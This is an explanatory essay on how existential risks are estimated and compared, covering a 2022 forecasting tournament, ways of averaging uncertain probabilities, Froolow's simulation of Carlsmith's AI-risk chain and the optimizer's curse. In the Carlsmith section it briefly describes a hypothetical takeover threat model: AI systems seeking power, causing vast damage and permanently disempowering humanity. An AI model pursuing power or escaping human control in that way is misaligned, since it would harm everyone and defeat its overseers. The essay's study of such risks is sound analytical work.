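The most systematic attempt to compare the risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is now four years old. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They made individual forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive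 arguments.

The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they also asked them to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who did this best. This method is called reciprocal scoring.

These are the median forecasts that Hadshar reports, alongside Ord's estimates. The forecasts are from superforecasters unless marked otherwise. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

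| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| AI (domain experts) | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any source | 9.05% | 1% | 17% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, and their estimates for natural causes other than disease are within a factor of three. Their estimates differ by a factor of 26 for AI and more than 300 for engineered pathogens. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from Ord's third step. The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the rest because the organisers asked about pathogens only in a single survey after the tournament, as its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

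The superforecasters' figures for separate sources add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any source. These figures are medians, which don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have had unlisted dangers in mind. Still, anyone who uses these numbers has to choose between the two totals.

The medians hide enormous disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of the tournament data, pools both groups and gives the spread as yearly risks. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out forecasts of exactly zero, most of which came from superforecasters. Converted into totals for 2023 to 2100, its figures are:

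| Source of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1,100,000 | 1.0% | 37% | 390,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 5,700 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 in 6,600,000 | 0.005% | 1% | 66,000 |

Estimates for AI have the widest range, as Ord would expect. But forecasters' estimates differed by a much larger factor for natural causes than for nuclear war, even though the evidence on natural causes is much better. Few people have practice distinguishing a risk of one in a hundred thousand from one in ten million, which may explain much of the spread. The range of opinion is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone could know about a risk. In percentage points, the ranges follow the expected order, with 37 points for AI, 4 for nuclear war and 1 for natural causes.

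The debate hardly narrowed any of this. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Some blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. They had argued in written threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

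People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general.

Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by that measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar cautions against giving this much weight, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

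The phrasing of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. The odds version may also have included more examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's employees guessed that wording affected tournament participants less, but even a much smaller effect would change the figures substantially. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which they expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but to automate all human labour only by 2116.

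### How the forecasters have done since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that the forecasts were most clearly wrong about AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

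The wider results don't support trusting the experts' 3% estimate for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall, both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

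The misses on AI are relevant to one part of the risk estimate, which is when advanced AI will arrive. Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, by 2070, they raised it to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Being wrong about timing could therefore explain a factor of about four in the superforecasters' estimate, but correcting it would not close the gap with the experts, whose estimate was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same date.

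In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out what else divided them. It has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

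total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Each part accounted for about half. These were forecasts about AI progress and its effects, so the split may not hold for extinction. But each person in the tournament gave only a single probability, not how unsure they were of it, so the ranges in the table above probably understate the uncertainty.

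The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive and the first update to its 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. If superforecasters still reason as they did in 2022, becoming more confident that AGI will arrive by 2070 should move their estimate of extinction towards the 1% they gave when they assumed it would. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave, which revisited the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, from AI and from any source.

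### Numbers that measure different things

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. In the superforecasters' estimates, whether AI or nuclear weapons are the greater danger depends on the outcome. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

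Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, such as an AI system taking permanent control but leaving people alive. The tournament's definition of extinction excludes that outcome. This difference explains some of the 26-fold gap between Ord's estimate for AI and the superforecasters', but nobody has measured how much.

Estimates for different time horizons are also hard to convert, because the superforecasters didn't expect every risk to build up at a steady rate. At a steady rate, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.8 times the risk by 2050, the ratio of the two periods counted from 2023. Their estimate for natural causes other than disease comes close to this, rising 3.1 times. But their estimate for nuclear extinction rises 7.4 times, and their estimate for AI rises nearly 13 times, from 0.03% to 0.38%. They expected most of the danger from AI to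 come in the second half of the century, so spreading their 2100 estimate evenly across the years would badly misstate what they believed.

### Which methods suit which risks

Beard and colleagues rate each estimation method on its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use it and how useful its results are. The table gives their ratings on the first three criteria.

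| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Risks it has been applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | Asteroids, climate change, pandemics |
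| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Most risks |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | AI, nuclear war |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Pandemics, nuclear war |

Extrapolation needs a record of past events, so it suits asteroids and volcanoes but is unreliable for engineered pandemics. Large-scale models are useful where scientists have already built them for milder events, as with climate and influenza, though they rarely designed them for extreme cases. For nuclear war, a fault tree at least shows how a war could start and where someone might prevent it. A Bayesian network does the same but also allows for causes that affect one another. It needs a probability for every such link, and when there is little evidence, the modeller's starting assumptions can determine the result.

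For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured elicitation, in which experts answer, see each other's reasons and answer again. The tournament used a similar method two years later. Participants gave their reasons and were pressed to defend them, but the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

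## Turning a wide range into a single probability

A funder who takes seriously the disagreement about existential risk from AI might conclude that the risk is anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. To compare it with other risks, she needs a single number, usually the mean, the median or the geometric mean. With a range this wide, these can differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change which risk ranks first.

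### What it means to be unsure of a probability

A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so it can sound odd to say that its probability might be 1% or 10%. Sometimes giving several possible probabilities adds nothing to giving one. If you are 40% sure that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and 60% sure that she has a 45% chance, you could just say that she has a 55% chance.

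A distribution over probabilities is useful when each possible probability corresponds to a fact you don't know. Suppose a coin could have any bias, with every bias equally likely, and it lands heads three times. Biases towards heads are now more plausible, and the weighted average over all possible biases gives an 80% chance of heads on the next flip. The whole distribution still matters because it determines how much a fourth flip should change that estimate. With AI, the unknown fact might be how hard it is to make a very capable system do what its makers intend. Someone might put the risk at 1 in 100,000 if this is easy and 1 in 10 if it is hard.

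Let q_i be the probability of catastrophe in scenario i, and let w_i be your credence, or degree of belief, that scenario i is the true one. The probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = Σ w_i q_i

The single probability is the arithmetic mean of the possible values of the risk, weighted by your credence in each. It follows from the law of total probability, so anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the result.

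The mean is also the right number for a one-off choice whose payoff is proportional to the risk. Suppose a programme would remove a fraction r of the risk, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth V. The programme is worth r·V·q_i in scenario i, so on average it is worth r·V·P(X), however widely the possible risks are spread. A funder who is certain that the risk is 1% should pay the same for the programme as one who thinks 0% and 2% equally likely, if neither can learn more before deciding.

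This changes if the programme works better in some scenarios than in others. The average of r·q is the average of r times the average of q, plus the covariance of r and q. Suppose AI is equally likely to carry a 1% risk or a 99% risk, and people can do little to change the risk in either case. The mean risk is 50%, but a safety programme might achieve very little. If the programme works best where the risk is greatest, it is worth more than the two averages suggest.

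### Credence spread over four orders of magnitude

Suppose the funder spreads her credence evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. She gives a quarter of it to each factor of ten, so she thinks a risk between 1% and 10% exactly as likely as one between 0.001% and 0.01%. Her probability density at a risk of p is 1/(p · ln 10,000), and her mean is

(0.1 − 0.00001) / ln 10,000 = 0.09999 / 9.21 ≈ 1.1%

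Her median and geometric mean are both only 0.1%. The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of the possible risks and exponentiating the result. About three quarters of her credence lies below the mean of 1.1%, so she can consistently act on that number while saying that the risk is probably lower.

The top tenth of the logarithmic range, from about 4% to 10%, contributes 60% of the mean. Ruling out that tenth would lower her mean to about 0.5%, while ruling out the bottom tenth would raise it only to 1.2%. If she decided that the risk might be as low as one in a billion and extended her range down to match, her median would fall by a factor of a hundred and her mean by half. Disagreements about whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion concern a part of the range that hardly affects the mean.

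This can look absurd in extreme cases. In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that we live in a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, so he gives 1% credence to each factor of ten from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. His median is 1 in 10⁵⁰, but his mean is about 1 in 230, and a few days later the mean appears in a headline as a renowned cosmologist's prediction of doom. He would be mad to switch on a machine that would remove the danger but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe, yet the mean implies that he should.

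The arithmetic is correct, so the fault must lie in the credences. The cosmologist meant to express total ignorance, but he gave a 1% credence to the risk being above 10%, and that 1% supplies 90% of his mean. If he has no reason for it, he should make it far smaller. Spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude is a substantive assumption, and the mean depends on the upper end of the range. The funder, whose range spans four orders of magnitude, has a milder form of the same problem. If she lets the range run up to 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 10, her mean triples to 3.2%. Some people conclude that such questions shouldn't be given a single number.

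### Carlsmith's chain and Froolow's simulation

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, is the best-known attempt to use uncertainty itself to argue for a lower estimate of AI risk. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction.

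Froolow started from Joe Carlsmith's six-step chain leading to an existential catastrophe from AI: (1) by 2070, it becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems, which pursue what their makers intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly everyone; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, then multiplied the six to get a risk of about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

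The contest covered the risk after the invention of AGI, and only from systems that escape human control. Froolow therefore dropped the first step and added one to exclude deliberate misuse, then surveyed 42 readers of three websites where concern about AI is common. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
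|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
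| Risk when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

After reaching 18.7%, Froolow ran a simulation. Each round drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, with a separate draw each time, and multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the results were below 3% and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the results' odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%. Froolow made that the headline figure but put more weight on the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

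So many results are low because a single low answer greatly reduces the product, and no high answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that result unchanged.

### Where the 1.6% comes from

Froolow calculated both 18.7% and 1.6% from the same 42 sets of answers. The second figure is lower because Froolow averaged the answers differently, not because of new evidence about AI.

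An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of odds combines n probabilities by converting each to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. Froolow did this for each row of the table. Using the ordinary mean for each row instead gives a product of about 9.7%, roughly half of 18.7%.

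The simulation does not meaningfully change the ordinary mean. When a computer draws quantities independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however widely each one varies. The mean of the 5,000 results therefore had to be near 9.7%, and it was 9.65%. The rest of the fall, from 9.65% to 1.6%, comes from taking the geometric mean of the results instead of the ordinary mean.

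Critics objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to average across worlds we might be living in. One of them pointed out that the simulation gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be as low as 1.6%.

Another critic gave the example of a bet that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and 25% overall. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, so you should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down. The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as odds at which it would bet,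 so for the contest's purposes the survey's answer was nearer 10% than 1.6%. That was not a big enough change to win a prize.

Froolow accepted that the choice of mean decided whether the fund should change its estimate, but didn't think either mean was clearly right. They thought the mistake was to look for a single number at all. An average can be a poor guide to decisions because it may not describe any actual case. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that people have 1.97 legs on average should still order trousers with two legs.

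Froolow gives a better argument for keeping the whole distribution, using the example of a house buyer. She hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all the others 1%. If the average is 10%, the chance that she has a bad house is about 18%. Her risk this year is 10% either way. Over five years, a steady 10% would give a 41% chance of fire, but the mixture gives only 22%, because most of the danger falls on a few houses that will probably burn early. The mixture also gives her a strong reason to find out who wired her house.

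This is right about houses, but Froolow's simulation doesn't provide the same kind of distribution for AI. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk. The survey records both answers as 50%. The spread in the simulation therefore shows how much the respondents disagree, not how the danger varies with some hidden fact about AI that research might uncover.

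It is also too easy to show that we probably live in a low-risk world, because any 10% risk can be described as a 90% chance of a world where the catastrophe doesn't happen and a 10% chance of one where it does. Described this way, we probably live in a world with no risk, but the risk is still 10%. A split into high-risk and low-risk worlds is only useful if it corresponds to something people could find out or change.

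Mixing answers from different people causes another problem. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Her product is one in a million and his is 94%, so their average is 47%. If you instead draw each step at random from one of them, the average product is only 2.6%, because almost every draw includes some of Aida's low answers. Froolow called correlation between a respondent's answers the strongest objection to the method and checked its effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The products had a mean of about 17.3%, nearly twice the simulation's 9.65%, and a geometric mean of 2.3%.

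A few very low answers also greatly lowered the headline estimate. When Froolow trimmed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Why the method works for aliens

Froolow took the simulation from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. The simulation was sound there because the puzzle depends on how likely it is that there are no alien civilisations, and being more uncertain about the number can make zero more likely. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so an empty sky is no surprise. But if God tosses a coin to decide whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33%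 risk of extinction, the chance of extinction is 18%, the average of the two.

A later interactive model, built with the software Analytica, includes the same distinction. It uses Carlsmith's original steps and his reviewers' estimates for each one. For each step, it fits a curve to the spread of those estimates, which is called meta-uncertainty. In one run, this implied a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and a 10% chance that she would put it above 15%.

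The model lets a user start from Carlsmith's 5% estimate and gradually widen the spread around each of his inputs. As the spread widens, the median falls to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moves. The mean drops slightly only because the model's builders hold each input's median fixed. They concluded that uncertainty only appears to make the world safer, and that someone who has to act can reduce the whole distribution to its mean. The distribution is still useful for showing how far new evidence might move a person's view.

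A smaller example shows why the median is unreliable here. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal credence. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the median is 9% and the mean is 25%. Suppose instead that humanity survives only if two safeguards both hold, and each has a 10% or 90% chance of holding, again with equal credence. The median risk is then 91% and the mean is 75%. If each step or safeguard had a probability of exactly 50%, the risks would be 25% and 75%. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median in the first case and raises it in the second, but doesn't change the mean in either.

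### One road to catastrophe

Using the right mean doesn't fix a badly built model. Carlsmith's chain is conjunctive, meaning the catastrophe occurs only if every step does. Several critics thought this biases the answer downwards, whichever mean you take.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can give too low an estimate of the risk. One reason is that the chain counts only the routes to catastrophe that pass through every step. If a researcher thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, the estimate leaves out most of them. Another reason is that people dislike giving extreme answers. Someone who thinks a step is nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened may still say 80%, and repeating this caution over six steps makes the product much lower. Six numbers picked at random between 10% and 90% have an average product of about 1.6%, so a long chain can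 produce a low estimate even when the answers contain no information.

Froolow replied that people with a different model should publish it, since a literature search had found enough numbers to use only in Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews of it. Froolow also tried merging some of the steps, which removed many of the lowest results but hardly changed the geometric mean. Because the contest asked only about AI that escapes human control, a model with more routes to catastrophe might attribute some of the danger to deliberate misuse and so lower the estimate.

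The lack of published alternatives is not evidence that the chain is complete, though the critics can fairly be faulted for offering no rival model. They proposed building several models, deciding how much credence each deserves, and averaging their answers. The Analytica model takes a small step in this direction by letting users give weight to considerations from outside the chain, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, or the fact that humans displaced less intelligent species. Its builders also wanted to add a model in which survival needs several things to go right, but warned that this could err in the other direction, because humanity has often coped without a plan.

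### Pooling other people's forecasts

Froolow's case for the geometric mean came from research on combining forecasts from several people, which is a different task. People confuse the two tasks because both turn a list of probabilities into a single one.

When the funder averages over her own scenarios, exactly one of them is true and she has a credence in each, so the only coherent answer is the arithmetic mean weighted by those credences. Ten forecasters differ from ten scenarios because they have mostly read the same evidence, and each has turned it into a number with some error. The task is to use all ten numbers to work out what the evidence supports.

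One advantage of combining estimates with the geometric mean of odds is that it treats a catastrophe and its absence alike, so their pooled probabilities always add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't guarantee this. If one person estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and another estimates 99%, it gives about 10% for catastrophe and about 10% for no catastrophe, while the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each.

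It also doesn't matter whether you pool the forecasts before or after new evidence comes in. Suppose everyone agrees that some new finding is L times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds o_i become L·o_i. The geometric mean of the new odds is then

(L·o₁ × L·o₂ × … × L·oₙ)^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

so the pooled odds also rise by a factor of L, just as they would for a single person. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't generally behave this way.

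The rule used to combine forecasts of an existential risk can greatly change the result. Suppose three people estimate the probability of extinction from AI at about 1 in 1,100,000, 1% and 37%, which were the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile in the 2022 tournament. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 12.7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.18%, about 70 times lower than the arithmetic mean.

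The low figure comes almost entirely from the first person. If she lowered her estimate by another factor of a thousand, the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten, and if she said zero, it would be zero whatever the others thought. Froolow had to change answers of 0% to 1% for this reason. In a nuclear risk estimate, the forecasting group Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each component and pooled the other five. One alarmed person can keep the arithmetic mean high. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers in either direction, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the other answers are.

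Averaging can also be the wrong method. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 10%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who has both should be at about 55%, but any average of the two estimates is 10%. Researchers on existential risk mostly share their evidence, so averaging their estimates is probably less of a problem than averaging those of two witnesses to a crime.

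The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts from people who are about equally well informed and have seen much the same evidence, although Ord and others have argued against making it the default. It is a poor choice if the forecasters disagree because they have different models of the world and one of those models is roughly right. The funder should then treat the forecasts as her own scenarios, estimate how likely each model is to be the right one, and use those probabilities as weights in an arithmetic mean.

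One of Froolow's critics suggested pooling people's answers for each input with the geometric mean of odds, putting a distribution around each input, working out the resulting distribution for the risk, and acting on its arithmetic mean. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how wide the distributions should be, and the forecasters' disagreement is only a rough guide.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

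So far the uncertainty has been about the numbers that go into an argument. The argument may also be mistaken, and this matters most for risks that look tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

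P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not-A)·P(not-A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is flawed then contributes one in a million to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

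The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test used too narrow a model, which ignored the part that lithium-7 would play, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, a mix-up between imperial and metric units.

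Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its evidence was that similar collisions happen naturally in space without destroying stars. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there was a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis had estimated.

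The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the anthropic shadow. They repaired the argument and got an even lower figure, under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X|not-A), may be small even when the probability that it is flawed, P(not-A), is not.

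Physicists gave a layered argument that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that neutral ones able to consume planets quickly would already have consumed stars we can still see. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. Ord and colleagues approved of this approach but thought the case still needed more work. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives out of 6.5 billion, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

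Doubt about an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because nearly any other answer is higher. If the estimate were middling, the same doubt could just as well lower it. Even if there is a 90% chance that this correction is misguided and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

The weak point is P(X|not-A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected risk would be 1 in 10,000, the same as Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes. A writer who wants a frightening number can get one by choosing a high value for this input. For natural hazards, humanity's survival so far provides a separate check, suggesting that their combined risk is below about 0.15% per century. If there were a 1% chance that astronomers' arguments about asteroids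 were badly wrong, that ceiling would limit the extra risk to about 1.5 in 100,000. That would be fifteen times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, but still more than 6,000 times lower than his estimate for AI. New technologies have no such survival record to limit how far a bad argument could understate their risk.

The correction has little effect on large estimates unless the argument is quite likely to fail. Applying the two 1 in 1,000 figures to Ord's 10% for AI would give 9.99%. Arguments about AI deserve less trust than that, so the correction can raise or lower the estimate noticeably. Someone who starts from 10%, but thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning is wrong and that the risk is then 1%, should settle on 5.5%. Someone who starts from Froolow's 1.6%, but sees a 30% chance that the six-step chain leaves out important routes and that the risk is then 10%, should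 settle on about 4%. If the original number was an overall judgement, as Ord's was, it may already allow for mistaken arguments, and correcting it again would count that allowance twice.

The correction mainly raises the smallest risks in Ord's table. Raising the estimate for stellar explosions from one in a billion to one in a million shrinks the gap between the smallest risk and AI from eight orders of magnitude to five, but adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the total risk.

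## Correcting for having picked the largest estimate

Allowing for mistaken arguments mostly raises the smallest risks in Ord's table. The largest estimate in a table like this is probably too high because it was picked for being the largest, even if the estimator was no more likely to overestimate any given risk than to underestimate it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed a correction for it.

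### How ranking selects for errors

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives an example in which threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing human extinction and threat B has a 1% chance. An evaluator gets B nearly right, at 1.1%, but estimates A at 2%, which is eight times too high. Only this error makes A look like the greater danger. If she had instead underestimated A by a factor of eight, nobody would be discussing it. Even when the right threat ranks first, its estimate is probably too high, because another threat might have ranked first if the estimate had been too low.

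Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The higher estimate is too low only if both are, so there is a 75% chance that it is too high. The average overestimate grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of ten is too high by 1.54.

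The bias is largest when the options' true values are equal. If the true values are far apart, errors rarely change the order and the bias shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They had put the bias at 0.22 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, but their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54 because of a mistake in the original simulation.

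Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average error can't be negative. Call the option with the highest estimate i\* and the truly best option i′, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V(i\*) − μ(i\*) ≥ V(i\*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′)

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than i′, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i\*. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first averages zero or more.

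If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in being too optimistic about the option chosen. A funder who picks the top risk may therefore have picked well but be willing to pay too much to reduce it. The best correction depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that estimating the winner's value accurately may require a different method from minimising regret.

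### A simulation with 100 threats

Smith and Winkler model errors as additive, but errors in estimates of existential risk are more naturally multiplicative, since people's estimates differ by factors of ten. titotal simulated an evaluator who makes multiplicative errors while ranking 100 threats.

The simulation first gives each threat a true risk, equal to 10⁻⁷ divided by a random number between 0 and 1. This produces a power law with an exponent of 2, which means the chance of a true risk above x is proportional to 1/x. The evaluator's estimate is the true risk multiplied by an error factor of 10^N, where N is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 68% of her estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation caps estimates at 100%. She then ranks the threats, and the simulation records how far the top estimate is from that threat's true risk.

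In one run, the top threat had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically had an estimated chance of about 1 in 100 of ending humanity, but a true chance of about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was by a factor of about 60,000.

titotal then varied the settings one at a time:

| Change to the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
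|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About a million times |
| Power-law exponent of 4 instead of 2 | Little changed |
| Power-law exponent of 1.5 | Noticeably smaller, but still large |
| Errors of one order of magnitude instead of two | About 100 times smaller |
| Errors of three orders of magnitude | About 100 times larger |
| Every threat underestimated by a further factor of 1,000 | Still ten times or more |

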